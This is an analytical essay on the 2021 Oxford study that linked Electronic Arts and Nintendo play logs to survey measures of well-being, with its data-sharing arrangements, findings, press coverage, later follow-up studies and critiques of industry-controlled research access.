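# The 2021 Oxford video game study as a model for researchers' access to company data

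## How two game companies came to share their play logs

The 2021 Oxford video game study examined how time spent playing video games relates to well-being. Niklas Johannes, Matti Vuorre and Andrew Przybylski conducted it at the Oxford Internet Institute, a social science department of the University of Oxford. Between August and October 2020 they surveyed adults who played either *Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville*, a cartoonish shooting game from Electronic Arts, or *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, a Nintendo game in which players build up and decorate an island. Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America supplied their records of when those people had played. The researchers announced their results in November 2020, and the journal *Royal Society Open Science* published the paper, *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, in February 2021.

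The three authors found a small positive relation between play time and well-being. They also proposed their way of working with the companies as "a template for transparent, robust and credible research on games and health". The finding and the template need separate evidence. The arrangement could be worth copying even if the finding does not hold for other games. It could also have left the companies with more control than an independent study should allow, even if the finding is correct.

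### Why the researchers wanted logs

Almost all earlier research on games and mental health relied on self-report. Researchers asked people how many hours they had played and treated the answers as their play time. Game companies have better data in the form of telemetry, the records a product logs automatically as people use it, such as when a session starts and ends. Johannes and colleagues wrote that the field had still relied on self-report because questionnaires are easy to run and the industry had hesitated to work with independent scientists.

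Players' reports of their own play time can be biased as well as imprecise. Random errors usually make any link with well-being look weaker than it is. But errors can also depend on mood. If unhappy players tended to overestimate their hours and happy players did not, a survey would link heavy play to unhappiness even if both groups had played equally long. Johannes and colleagues cited some research on digital technology in which self-report had inflated the association with well-being and other research in which it had deflated it, so researchers could not correct the older results by adjusting them in one known direction.

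Meanwhile, health bodies were making decisions based on this evidence. The World Health Organization had added gaming disorder to its classification of diseases, and the American Psychiatric Association had listed a similar condition as a topic for further research. Many definitions of gaming disorder treat excessive play as a key criterion, yet researchers had measured it only by asking people about it. Before 2020, a few groups had combined server logs with surveys, mainly to study leadership and friendship among players. Johannes and colleagues knew of no successful collaboration with a game company to study well-being.

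### Pressure on the companies

Przybylski had described the obstacle to members of Parliament in February 2019. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019), he pointed out that a psychologist cannot walk into a virtual space and observe it, as one might a playground, because a company owns it. He was also wary of joint studies. When a data scientist at Facebook or Google proposes one, he said, "they set the rules because they are a giant organisation", while the academic side is a team of four or five. He also said that society could not trust individual researchers with such data and that social science teams would have to grow as large as those in physics, though the paper from his own collaboration with industry had three authors.

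In 2019, two House of Commons committees called for companies to share data with researchers. In January, the Science and Technology Committee, in *Impact of social media and screen-use on young people's health*, asked social media companies to give bona fide researchers anonymised, high-level data, and asked the government to consider what legislation would improve access. In September, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee addressed games in *Immersive and addictive technologies*. It blamed the lack of robust evidence partly on "companies' unwillingness to share data about patterns of play". It wanted the government to require games companies to share aggregated player data with researchers and to fund independent research through a levy.

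According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Games industry should contribute to research into 'problem gaming', Parliament report recommends*, Electronic Arts had told that committee it could not say how long people played its football game *FIFA*. The company said it did not record play time, although it did record how long players stayed connected. The committee rejected this claim outright. About a year later, the company was preparing session records of another game for Oxford. Those records contained start and end times, from which the researchers had to calculate the hours played. A company may well have the data needed to calculate play time even if it has no figure with that label.

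The change came about without a new law. In the UK government's *Government response to the Digital, Culture, Media & Sport Select Committee Report* (June 2020), ministers declined to impose a levy for the time being and promised to explore a mechanism for requesting and analysing industry data. Electronic Arts voluntarily emailed its first invitations two months later.

Przybylski says the World Health Organization frightened the industry into sharing data. In Oxford Sparks' *Are video games good for my mental health?* (2021), a university podcast, he said companies had withheld data in case the results looked embarrassing. They could shrug off accusations about aggression or satanism, but a medical diagnosis was more serious, and people in the industry began to see a need for serious research. He had made the same case to them himself, calling data sharing with independent scientists "their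 only way out of this mess" in PC Gamer's *Researcher warns of incoming regulations if the games industry isn't more transparent*. This is his account of the companies' motives, not their own, but it is plausible. If it is right, both companies had a stake in the outcome of the debate over addiction, so the terms on which they took part are important.

### The terms of the deal

Talks with several major game companies began in 2019, according to Refractor's *Landmark study finds link between playing video games and well-being*. Przybylski told Oxford Sparks that they covered the state of the scientific literature, how much control a company could give up, ethics and law, and how players would feel about becoming research participants. He also mentioned the technical problem of moving the data and protecting the results against manipulation. He did not explain how the parties settled any of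 these issues.

Arrangements of this kind normally rest on a data-sharing agreement, a contract under which a company gives particular researchers data on stated terms. Neither the researchers' paper nor the university's announcements include the terms of such a contract. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether either company had review rights, which would have let it check or change what the researchers received or published. They also cannot tell whether a company could have withdrawn its data after seeing a draft, what Electronic Arts could do with the survey answers it had collected, or which records the companies chose not to offer.

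Two accounts of the study's independence differ slightly. Przybylski told Refractor that his team had designed, analysed and published the work independently of the companies, which had supplied the data without any guess about what the findings would be. According to the more exact statement that accompanied the journal version, in Scimex's *Small link between video gaming and wellbeing*, the industry partners "reviewed study design" and helped with data collection, but had no role in the analysis, the decision to publish or the writing. The researchers also discussed the survey's structure with Electronic Arts, according to the paper. The claim of independence is therefore well supported for analysis and publication, but too strong for design. Even for publication, the statement covers only what the companies did, not what the contract would have entitled them to do if they had disliked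 the results.

The Oxford Internet Institute's earlier press release, *Groundbreaking new study says time spent playing video games can be good* (November 2020), listed the companies' in-kind technical contributions among the sources of support and said that "the funders" had no role in study design. Readers learned only from the later, fuller statement that the companies had reviewed the design.

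The two statements agree about money. The London-based Huo Family Foundation and the Economic and Social Research Council, a UK public funding body, gave grants. Electronic Arts and Nintendo of America gave technical help in kind, and the authors declared no competing interests. In March 2023 Przybylski spoke about this study and two later ones at the Game Developers Conference, and Machkovech (2023), in *Sticking your head in the sand won't help*, reported that Oxford had been "the sole funder". Taken literally, that is wrong for the 2021 paper, but the phrase is the reporter's paraphrase. Przybylski may have meant only that no company money paid for the research, which fits the published statements. Still, the study could not have happened without staff time from the two companies, and that time has a value.

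### Two routes from the companies to Oxford

The study depended on linkage, which means joining a person's usage records to their survey answers. The companies and the researchers did this without names by using hashed IDs. A hash function scrambles an account number into a code. The same account always produces the same code, and someone who sees only the code cannot easily work back to the account. If the same code appears with survey answers in one file and play sessions in another, a researcher can match the two without learning who the player is. The company can normally trace its own codes back to the accounts it holds.

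Electronic Arts ran most of the fieldwork for its game. The researchers designed the questionnaire, and the company programmed it and hosted it on Decipher, an online survey platform. In early August 2020, the company emailed 50,000 adult players in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, who had 48 hours to respond. It then pulled telemetry for the players it had invited, matched this to the invitations by hashed ID, and sent Oxford the survey and telemetry files. Once the researchers had joined the files and confirmed that the data could answer their questions, the company emailed another 200,000 players at the end of September and gave them 96 hours to respond.

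For Nintendo's players, the Oxford researchers ran the questionnaire themselves on formr, an open-source survey tool. They asked the same questions and changed only the survey's appearance. On 27 October, Nintendo of America emailed links to 342,825 adult players in the United States, who had seven days to answer. The researchers then gave Nintendo the respondents' hashed IDs, and Nintendo sent back the telemetry for those IDs.

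Electronic Arts held both the responses and the logs before Oxford had either, so it could in principle have read the answers, worked out the correlation first, altered a file, or traced a report of low mood to a named account. Nothing suggests that it did any of this. Nintendo learned which of its players had responded but not what they had told the researchers, so it could hardly have adjusted its logs to suit their answers. An article on the University of Oxford's website, *Gaming may not be as bad as you think*, described the companies' data as "blind". The procedure supports that description for Nintendo, but its accuracy for Electronic Arts depends on the company's good conduct.

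Whoever hosts a survey also has a little control over how things are measured. The survey asked players to estimate how long they had played in the previous two weeks. Decipher capped answers at 40 hours and 59 minutes, whereas formr had no limit. Johannes and colleagues report that the cap affected only a handful of people, though it would have mattered much more in a study of very heavy players.

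The Oxford researchers had to trust both companies about who received an invitation. The paper reports the number of emails, the countries and the minimum age, but not how either company drew up its mailing list. A list that left out lapsed players, or people who had complained, could produce a selection effect, a distortion that arises because those who take part differ from those who do not. The researchers could not have detected it from the files they received.

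The researchers also had to trust the logs, which were sometimes imprecise. For *Plants vs. Zombies*, a session began when a player entered the game's central area, but its end was harder to determine because the player might start another round or walk away and leave the game running. Some sessions therefore overlapped, and the researchers merged them, keeping the shared start and the latest end. Nintendo's start and end times were sometimes inaccurate for the same reasons, but the company also supplied a duration for each session, which its staff had verified. The researchers added up those durations and used the start and end times only to select sessions from the two weeks before the survey.

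Missing logs are similarly hard to interpret. Electronic Arts had matching telemetry for 471 of the 518 people who finished its survey. Of the 6,011 people who responded to the *Animal Crossing* survey, 2,756 had telemetry within the two-week window. Many of the others may not have played during those two weeks, but a researcher cannot tell from a missing record alone whether the person didn't play or the company failed to log or send the data.

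### Consent and open data

Electronic Arts emailed players an invitation to join a research project on "Understanding Shifting Patterns of Videogame Play and Health Outcomes". The company told them that it would link their answers to their play data and that the research team would analyze the data and report the results independently. Participants could stop at any time and received no payment. The University of Oxford's Central University Ethics Committee approved the study. Johannes and colleagues describe the procedure for Nintendo's players as similar.

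According to the authors, all of the more than 6,500 respondents gave informed consent, and the companies had usable logs for over 3,000 of them. Some press coverage muddled this, including GamesIndustry.biz's *Oxford University study shows video games can benefit well-being and mental health*, which reported the smaller number as the respondents who had agreed to share telemetry. Electronic Arts pulled telemetry for the players it had invited in the first wave, and the authors do not say whether the file it sent to Oxford included people who had ignored the email. Such records would help researchers compare those who answered with those who did not, but they would come from people who had not consented.

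The researchers put their materials, data and code on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2020) explain on the website documenting the analysis that they processed the raw files only minimally, for instance to remove test runs of the survey. Anyone can therefore repeat the calculations, or merge the overlapping sessions by another rule and see whether the result changes. This access helps protect against selective reporting by the researchers and against pressure on them to do it. It does not help with the mailing lists or with anything that went wrong before the companies sent their files. Publication may also weaken the separation that the Nintendo route achieved. If the public files keep exact session times, a company could identify a respondent by checking which account had played at those times, regardless of the code used in the file.

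The repository also holds far more data about *Plants vs. Zombies* than the paper uses. Electronic Arts supplied the game mode and level of each session, shots fired and hit, damage dealt, kills and deaths, and when players advanced a rank. It also recorded the gestures players made to one another and when they became friends in the game. Johannes and colleagues analysed none of this but invited others to explore it. Nintendo sent only the sessions and their length, so researchers who want to study what people did in a game, not just how long they played, can use only the data from the few hundred *Plants vs. Zombies* players.

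## What the study found and how much it shows

### Measuring mood, motives and hours

Johannes and colleagues used an established 12-item scale to measure affective well-being, which is how often a person has pleasant feelings compared with unpleasant ones. Players rated how often over the previous two weeks they had experienced six positive feelings, such as happiness, and six negative ones, such as fear. Ratings ran from 1 (very rarely or never) to 7 (very often or always). The researchers subtracted the average negative rating from the average positive rating, which gives a score between −6 and 6. The scale measures recent mood. It does not diagnose depression or addiction, and the study had no other measure of either.

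Players answered a second questionnaire about their experience of the game. It draws on self-determination theory, according to which an activity adds to well-being when it suits people's own motives and satisfies their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (a sense of connection with others). Players rated statements about those needs, enjoyment and extrinsic motivation, which here means playing under pressure or for an outside purpose, such as escape. Only people who had played with others in the previous two weeks saw the statements on relatedness.

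Play time was the total hours logged in the two weeks before a person took the survey. Calculating it took some judgement. In *Plants vs. Zombies*, one session took up 107 overlapping rows of the log, according to *Process PVZ data*, a page of the researchers' online documentation. Merging such rows avoids counting the same minutes twice, but it counts any gap within a session as play.

The *Animal Crossing* logs had a different fault. *Process AC:NH data* shows that in 93% of sessions the recorded start time was the same as the end time or later. The researchers partly attribute such errors to wrongly set clocks on players' consoles. The session lengths Nintendo supplied did not depend on those clocks, but the researchers still used the recorded dates to select the two weeks. The analysis could therefore have left out a player whose console showed the wrong month.

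### From invitation to analysis

The main results rest on about 3,000 of the nearly 600,000 people whom the companies invited.

| | *Plants vs. Zombies* | *Animal Crossing* |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 250,000 | 342,825 |
| People who answered | 518 (0.21%) | 6,011 (1.75%) |
| Respondents with matching logs | 471 | 2,756 |
| Players in the main analysis | 468 | 2,537 |

Giving people more time to reply made almost no difference to the response rate. In the first *Plants vs. Zombies* wave, 94 of 50,000 people replied within a two-day window. In the second, which stayed open twice as long, 424 of 200,000 people replied, according to *Describe & explore*, another page of the documentation.

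The large loss among *Animal Crossing* respondents is harder to explain. Some of it is due to people who had not played in the previous two weeks, as 1,233 respondents said they had not. But *Process AC:NH data* also shows that 2,017 of the 4,602 people who said they had played had no logged hours, and they make up most of the 3,219 respondents without logs. Another 119 people said they had not played, but Nintendo's records showed that they had. Random technical faults would do little harm beyond shrinking the sample, but the missing records could distort the results if they were related to how people play. The paper does not examine this possibility.

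The losses at the last step were smaller. The researchers removed extreme values and a few people who had given the same answer to every item. About 200 *Animal Crossing* players with logs had no usable well-being score.

The Oxford Internet Institute's press release gave the sample as 3,274 players. That figure adds all 518 people who answered the *Plants vs. Zombies* survey to only the 2,756 *Animal Crossing* respondents who had matching logs. Counting only matched players for both games gives 3,227. The 47 extra people make no difference to the findings, but the release also said that 3,274 players "were asked" to complete the survey, which obscures the fact that about 99% of the people invited did not answer.

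The Associated Press' *Study suggests video games can help mental health* and Lau's *Playing video games could boost mental health, says new Oxford University study* repeated the wrong total. The Associated Press also placed *Animal Crossing* players in Britain and Canada, though Nintendo had invited only Americans. The British Psychological Society published the correct numbers two days after the press release, in Warren's (2020) *Study finds people who played video games for longer had greater wellbeing*.

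### How well players knew their own hours

On average, players overestimated their time over the two weeks by 1.6 hours in *Plants vs. Zombies* and 0.5 hours in *Animal Crossing*. Individual errors were much larger, but overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out. The standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, was 11.8 hours for *Plants vs. Zombies* and 15.8 hours for *Animal Crossing*. Warren wrote that estimates were off by about two hours, which is close to the average for *Plants vs. Zombies* but greatly understates individual players' errors.

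On average, a player who had logged ten more hours of *Plants vs. Zombies* than another estimated only 3.4 hours more. For *Animal Crossing*, the difference was 4.9 hours. Logged time explained about 15% of the variation in players' estimates for each game, so a researcher with only the estimates would often have ranked players incorrectly by playtime.

Some of the mismatch must come from the logs, which had faulty clocks and missing sessions. Still, Johannes and colleagues had good reason to distrust self-reports as a substitute for logged play.

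### A small positive link

Players who logged ten more hours over the two weeks reported well-being that was, on average, 0.10 standard deviations higher in *Plants vs. Zombies* and 0.06 higher in *Animal Crossing*. The 95% confidence intervals (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) were 0.02 to 0.18 and 0.03 to 0.09, respectively. In each game, play time explained about 1% of the variation in well-being (an R² of 0.01). If well-being follows a bell curve, in 100 pairs of *Animal Crossing* players whose play time differs by ten hours, the one who played more would report higher well-being in about 52.

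To judge whether a difference of this size matters, the researchers used a rule proposed by Norman and colleagues that people notice a change in their health when it reaches about half a standard deviation. At 0.06 standard deviations per ten hours, reaching that threshold would take about 83 hours of *Animal Crossing* in two weeks, or six hours a day. The estimate is uncertain, so the total could be anywhere from 56 to 167 hours. The larger estimate for *Plants vs. Zombies* gives 50 hours, but with a much wider range.

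Anvari and Lakens found that people may notice a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Johannes and colleagues wrote that roughly three and a half hours of play might be associated with a difference that large, but didn't say over what period. The figure only makes sense per day, since three and a half hours over two weeks would be associated with a difference of just 0.02 standard deviations. According to GamesIndustry.biz, Przybylski used a similar figure when he told the BBC that someone who plays *Animal Crossing* for four hours every day is likely to report feeling significantly happier than someone who doesn't, though he added that this did not mean the game itself made people happy. Few players come near that amount. Those who said they had played and also had logs averaged 11.7 hours over the two weeks, or about 50 minutes a day.

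The researchers also checked whether the link was curved, as it would be if moderate play went with good mood and heavy play with bad. A curved model fitted no better than a straight line, but the study had very few heavy players to test this on. Only seven people in the *Animal Crossing* data had logged more than 80 hours, and nobody in the *Plants vs. Zombies* data had. The researchers had also removed 12 *Animal Crossing* play times as implausibly extreme, all of them above 99.8 hours, the highest value they kept. Some of those may have been consoles left running, but a hundred hours in two weeks is about seven hours a day, which a person can play. The straight line describes ordinary players fairly well, but the study provides little evidence about the heavy players at the centre of the debate over addiction.

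### Did the logs change the answer?

Johannes and colleagues wrote that well-being was more strongly associated with logged time than with self-reported time, and that they could have missed the association if they had relied on self-report alone. This is true of *Plants vs. Zombies*, where the estimate was 0.10 for logged time and 0.05 for self-report, and the confidence interval for self-report included zero. Even there, the two intervals overlap heavily. For *Animal Crossing*, the estimate was lower for logged time (0.06) than for self-report (0.07). The self-report analysis of that game also covered 5,487 people, more than twice as many as the analysis of logs, so a survey alone would have found the same link with greater precision.

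For the game that supplied most of the sample, the company's logs led to the same conclusion as the survey, which weakens one argument for using the study as a model. The logs were useful because they made that conclusion more credible. They showed that players' estimates of their own playing time are inaccurate, and using the logs avoided the objection that unhappy players may misjudge their hours.

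### Motives and needs

The researchers expected the link between play time and well-being to depend on why people played. More play might go with good mood when people played freely and with bad mood when they felt pressured to play. To test this, the researchers added the five motive and need scores to the analysis, along with terms that let that link vary with each score. None of those terms showed a consistent pattern.

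In both games, players who felt more autonomy and relatedness reported higher well-being, and players with more extrinsic motivation reported lower well-being. The associations for competence and enjoyment were positive but not statistically significant in both games. The Oxford Internet Institute nevertheless put competence first in its list of experiences that may contribute to well-being. The model explained 29% of the variation in well-being among *Plants vs. Zombies* players and 15% among *Animal Crossing* players.

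Those larger figures are not fairly comparable with the 1% for play time, because people rated their moods and their experience of the game in the same sitting. Someone who felt cheerful that day may have rated both more kindly, an error that does not affect logged hours. The Royal Society's news release, carried by Scimex, made this comparison when it said that motives and experiences "played a larger role" than play time.

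Once the model included motives and needs, play time was no longer significantly related to well-being. The authors advised against reading much into this. Play may improve mood by satisfying needs, in which case holding those needs constant hides part of its effect. The *Animal Crossing* analysis also shrank from 2,537 people to 1,430, because only people who had played with others answered the items on relatedness, and a smaller sample makes a small effect harder to detect.

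### Who answered, and when

So few players replied that a selection effect could account for the whole result. If heavy players who were miserable because of their play deleted the email, while contented heavy players were glad to reply, the respondents would show a positive link even if players as a whole had none. Selection could also hide a stronger link, for example if unhappy people who had barely played the game saw no point in replying. Because the link is so small, even a slight bias could create or hide it, and a bigger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem.

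Researchers could check part of this for one game. The paper does not make clear whether Electronic Arts' files covered players who had ignored the survey, but *Process PVZ data* confirms that they did. Researchers could compare those players' hours with the respondents' hours, although the moods of those who ignored the survey remain unknown. The paper does not include this comparison. By making the files public, the study's researchers also released play records, under scrambled codes, of people who had never reached the survey's consent question.

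Each player took the survey once, so the data cannot show whether play lifts mood, whether people in a good mood play more, or whether something else encourages both. The authors give income as an example, since richer people tend to be healthier and can more easily afford a console. Warren suggests free time as another.

The surveys also took place at an unusual time, during the pandemic, when people had fewer other ways to spend an evening. Both games are mild, and *Animal Crossing* has little competition in it. All respondents were adults.

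The researchers also had not preregistered the study by publishing an analysis plan before seeing the data. They called it exploratory and acknowledged that other choices could have given other results. They had to make many choices, including how to merge sessions and which values to treat as extreme. The survey also contained a second set of questions about feelings, on moods that came from playing the game, which the paper does not report. The open data make up for some of this, but readers cannot tell which analyses the researchers would have picked in advance.

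### Headlines and regulation

The paper's title claims only a correlation. The causal language began with the university, which announced in a press release that time spent playing "can be good for your wellbeing". Associated Press opened its story with a similar claim about mental health. The University of Oxford went further in an article on its website, saying that players believed they had benefited from long sessions, although the published analysis covers how people had felt, not what they thought had caused it. The same article quoted Przybylski's warning that the study did not show that all games are good for players.

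Specialists also disagreed about the strength of the evidence. Kowert (2021), writing in *Research Review* for Take This, a nonprofit that works on mental health in games, called the study "clear evidence" of a link, though she thought the cooperation with industry perhaps mattered more. Warren was also enthusiastic about the cooperation but thought much of the coverage had given too little attention to the paper's caveats.

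The authors went beyond their data on policy. They wrote that the study "speaks against an immediate need to regulate video games" to prevent addiction, and that regulation could withhold benefits from players. The second claim assumes that play improves mood, which they say elsewhere in the paper they cannot show. The first has a little more support. If these games seriously harmed most adults who played them for long hours, heavier players would probably report worse moods, unless happier people also tended to play more. Heavier players in the study did not report worse moods. But an average can hide a harmed minority, and the study did not measure addiction and included hardly any very heavy players and no children.

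Later research has also weakened the evidence for the link itself. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022), a larger study by three of the same researchers and a colleague, reported an average effect of play time close to zero. Hakman, Vuorre and Przybylski (2026) write that large studies based on digital records consistently find no meaningful association between play time alone and well-being. If they are right, limiting hours would do little to raise or lower the average player's well-being.

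## What happened when the model was repeated and criticised

Logs from a single game leave out everything else a person plays, so after the 2021 study Przybylski's team asked the three big console makers, Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony, for telemetry on all the games people played on their consoles. "That didn't go very well," he told the Game Developers Conference in 2023. According to Machkovech, he blamed complications in the data rather than the companies' attitude. Console makers hold data on the games they publish themselves (first-party) and on other publishers' games (third-party), and the way the two interact made the data hard to release. He gave no details in the reported remarks, but a console maker probably cannot share records of another company's game as freely as its own.

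### Seven publishers and three surveys

The team went back to asking for data on one game at a time, and seven publishers agreed. They included all three console makers. Sony supplied logs for *Gran Turismo Sport*, Microsoft for *Forza Horizon 4* and Nintendo again for *Animal Crossing*. Between May and September 2021, the publishers sent about 5.2 million invitations. Players could answer up to three surveys, roughly two weeks apart, and the publishers supplied six weeks of play records.

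Oxford hosted the survey for all seven games, so no company collected the answers, whereas Electronic Arts had collected them in 2020. The publishers also sent logs only for people who had consented, which Electronic Arts had not done.

The repeated surveys were the main improvement. A single survey can only compare different people. With three surveys, Vuorre and colleagues could compare each player with their own usual level. Their model estimates how far a person's play time and well-being depart from that level in each two-week period, and then relates the departures:

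well-being now = *a* × well-being in the previous period + *b* × play time in the previous period + error

The researchers mainly wanted to estimate *b*, which is positive if people who play more than usual in one period tend to feel better than usual in the next. A steady advantage such as a high income cannot easily produce this pattern, because it is already part of a person's usual level. A second equation reverses the roles to test whether mood affects later play.

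The statistical model cannot account for causes that change during the six weeks. Vuorre and colleagues give the example of leisure time, which might increase play now and well-being later. If play were slightly harmful, extra leisure could hide the harm. They therefore describe their aim as causal but their causal conclusions as tentative.

They found little or no effect. An extra hour of play per day predicted a rise of 0.03 points on the 2021 study's mood scale of −6 to 6. The 95% credible interval, the most likely range under the model, was −0.09 to 0.16. On a life satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, the estimate was −0.04, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.09. The researchers calculated that an average player would have to play ten more hours a day than usual to notice a change in mood. Mood had almost no effect on later play either.

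The study also compared people with one another, as the 2021 study had. Averaged over the seven games, people's usual play time had no clear relation to their usual well-being, so the small positive link found in 2021 did not reappear.

The evidence on motives was stronger. When players felt more interested in a game than usual, they later reported slightly higher life satisfaction. When they felt more pressured to play, they tended to report lower satisfaction, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

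The sample was much larger than in 2021, but selection was still a problem. The 38,935 players in the analysis were less than 1% of the invitations, and two of the seven games supplied about 85% of these players. The researchers excluded more than half of the people who had answered a well-being question because they had no logged play during the study. Only about 11,000 players answered the third survey, and those who dropped out had been less satisfied with life than those who stayed.

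Vuorre and colleagues tested how much these losses could affect the result. Play appeared to improve mood if they assumed that the missing players had felt worse than the model predicted, and to worsen it if they assumed that those players had felt better. The finding that play had almost no effect therefore depends partly on an assumption about how people who didn't answer felt. The researchers again published their data and code but had not preregistered the study.

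Przybylski said he had never had a paper rejected so many times, and that "the reviewers were right" about its compromises. He named one, the small number of games. Someone who plays less *Gran Turismo Sport* may have moved to another game, and the logs would record this as less play. More surveys of the same seven games could not have fixed this problem.

### Asking about mood during play

The 2022 design would also have missed any effect that faded within two weeks. To look for such brief effects, the team worked with FuturLab, the British developer of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game in which players clean objects with a pressure washer. The academics designed a research edition and a FuturLab programmer built it. Anyone who owned the game could download the edition, and 11,080 adults took part between August 2022 and March 2023.

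*An intensive longitudinal dataset of in-game player behaviour and well-being* (Vuorre, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) describes how the game showed players questions in pop-up messages, at most six times an hour. Players sometimes also got a question about their mood at login, before play began. The game recorded their actions in detail, including which window frame they had just washed.

The answers went directly to a database that FuturLab could not open. Before publishing the data with no restrictions on reuse, the researchers also replaced the players' hashed IDs so that the company could not use them to identify anyone. This is a stronger safeguard than in 2020, but if the public files keep exact event times, those could still reveal players' identities.

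*Affective Uplift During Video Game Play* (Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues, 2024) found that average mood across 8,695 players rose from 0.749 at the start of a session to 0.783 during play, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the rise came in the first 15 minutes. The study's statistical model predicted that 72% of similar players would feel better during play than at the start.

The study had no comparison activity, so the rise may reflect the start of free time rather than the game. People who download a special edition of a game to help researchers also probably like the game more than most players do. The result is compatible with the null findings over longer periods, since a game can cheer someone up for an evening without changing how they feel two weeks later. The paper reports no preregistered plan. The design also depended on a developer willing to alter its product.

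### Recruiting without the company's mailing list

In their next study with Nintendo, *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being* (2025), Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues recruited American adults themselves through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants used a QR code on Nintendo's website to retrieve an account identifier, which they gave to the researchers. Nintendo of America then used the identifier to look up each participant's play history. The company no longer chose whom to invite, which removed one of the main weaknesses of the 2021 arrangement.

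The final sample was 703 people, who had together played 150 Nintendo games for more than 140,000 hours. The researchers had preregistered the analysis, including when they would stop recruiting and how small a relation would have to be for them to call it negligible. They set that limit at 0.06 points of well-being, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each extra daily hour of play. They would rule out a relation that mattered only if the entire 99% confidence interval lay between −0.06 and 0.06.

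None of the four main estimates met this test. For general well-being, the estimate was 0.08, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.18. Ballou and colleagues concluded that they had found no relation but could not rule one out. Without a limit fixed in advance, they could more easily have presented the same numbers as proof that play time is harmless.

The sample contained few keen Nintendo players, and just over half had not played any of the company's games in the two weeks before the survey. Players who thought gaming supported the rest of their lives reported higher well-being, however much they played, but unhappy people may judge their gaming more harshly.

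Nintendo had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, according to the paper. The 2021 study reported less independence, because the companies had reviewed its design. But Nintendo still controlled the records, and it supplied them only for games that it or its close partners published. Those games made up 63% of the sample's play time on the console, and most were rated suitable for children. The study therefore provides little evidence about violent games or games from other publishers.

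### Open Play

By March 2023, Microsoft and Nintendo had agreed to supply data from across their consoles for a larger project, but Sony had not. The project produced Open Play, a dataset on adults in the United States and Britain, nearly all aged 18 to 40. Ballou, Földes and colleagues report in *Open Play* that they screened 34,922 people from two paid research panels. Of these, 1,978 linked a gaming account with recent activity and answered at least one survey. Participants answered surveys every two weeks for 12 weeks, and the Americans could also answer daily ones for the first 30 days.

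Participants linked their own accounts, but what happened next depended on the platform.

| Platform | How the researchers got the records | Surveyed participants with records | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (PC games) | Their own web app, using Steam's official interface | 1,503 | Hourly totals, not exact sessions |
| Nintendo Switch | Agreements with Nintendo's American and European companies | 547 | Other publishers' games |
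| Xbox | Agreement with Microsoft | 174 | Names of games; players in Britain |
| iPhone | Participants' screenshots | 95 | Daily totals only |
| Android phones | Participants' screenshots | 77 | Daily totals only |

About three-quarters of the surveyed participants contributed Steam records, for which the team needed no data-sharing agreement. The gaps in the console records also suggest that the problem behind the failed platform request persisted. Nintendo left out other publishers' games, and Microsoft replaced every title with a code but supplied genres and age ratings. The data include no records from PlayStation, which Ballou and colleagues put at about 19% of the gaming market.

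Unlike the 2021 paper, the dataset paper also discloses a term of the agreements, which bars Nintendo and Microsoft from linking the published survey answers to their own records. The rule is necessary because, as the researchers admit, someone could re-identify participants from their play histories and personal details. The licence forbids everyone else from trying to do so. The paper does not say whether the companies had the right to review publications.

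The researchers submitted their main analyses as a registered report, in which reviewers assess the questions and methods before the results exist. Reviewers of the 2022 study had criticised its compromises when it was too late to change them. The new plan, set out in Ballou, Földes and colleagues (2025) in *Psychological Wellbeing, Sleep, and Video Gaming*, covers psychological needs, late-night play and sleep, and whether the link between play time and well-being differs by genre.

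The dataset paper does not test these hypotheses, but researchers can already use the public data for other questions. Ballou used it in *Multi-platform Trace Data Reveal Demographic Differences in Video Game Play* to compare groups of players and found, for instance, that older players' busiest time came about an hour earlier in the day. He helped make the dataset, so his study shows that the files are usable but is not much of an outside check on them.

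### Access as a kind of funding

Better surveys and open files do not settle who decides what to study. Zendle and Wardle argued in *Debate*, a late 2022 article, that data sharing can create a conflict of interest even when a company pays the researchers nothing.

They argue that a company has to pay engineers, lawyers and communications staff to share data, so it will usually want something in return. Researchers work hard to win access, gain prestige from it and may need it for their next grant. They lose all this if the company withdraws, so they have a reason to protect the relationship, and the company's interests can become their own.

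The result may be what Zendle and Wardle call "pre-censorship", in which researchers propose only questions whose answers will probably suit the company. The company does not have to suppress findings or make threats. Each published study could be honest and accurate while the research as a whole gave a misleading picture, because nobody had asked the questions that were awkward for the company. Zendle and Wardle point to research on gambling and tobacco as a warning.

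Companies can gain from this kind of research, as FuturLab did. One of its programmers called the chance to measure players' satisfaction and well-being "invaluable" in an Oxford Internet Institute announcement. The company later publicised the mood study on its website, in *PowerWash Simulator x Oxford University research*, with a headline claim that 72% of players had an uplift in mood. The headline presented a model's prediction as a plain finding. This does not mean that FuturLab influenced the analysis, and the researchers say that it had no role in the mood paper. But a company that expected embarrassing results would have had less reason to build a research edition.

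In *Debate*, a reply in the same journal, Xiao (2023) described access as "quasi-funding" because companies can use it to direct research much as a funder can. He wrote that companies had supplied data on play time for the 2021 study, but that in five years of requests none had supplied data on how much players spent on loot boxes (packs of random virtual items). Researchers had to rely on what players said they spent.

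This pattern fits Xiao's argument but doesn't prove it. Spending records are commercially sensitive, and a company might refuse to release them whatever it expected a study to find. Independent researchers also had good reason to study play time, since health bodies were already treating excessive play as a possible disorder. Either way, if companies release data on play time but not on spending, researchers will learn much more about play time than about spending.

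Xiao gave a clearer example from his own work on Belgium's ban on loot boxes. He announced on social media that he would check whether companies were complying, and about two days later one of them appears to have responded by withdrawing a game from the Belgian market. He argued that if he had worked with the companies, more of them would have changed their behaviour before he could measure it. In such cases, he recommends doing independent research first and collaborating afterwards.

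### Getting data without an agreement

Zendle and Wardle want researchers to be able to get data without relying on a company's favour. One way is data donation, in which users obtain their own records, often through a legal right of access, and pass them to researchers. Another is an open interface from which any researcher can request data. Researchers can also build tracking tools that users install themselves. Zendle and Wardle stress that these tools should be open to everyone, because otherwise a single team could become the new gatekeeper. They were developing a tool that would let players donate their spending histories, the data that Xiao said companies had withheld.

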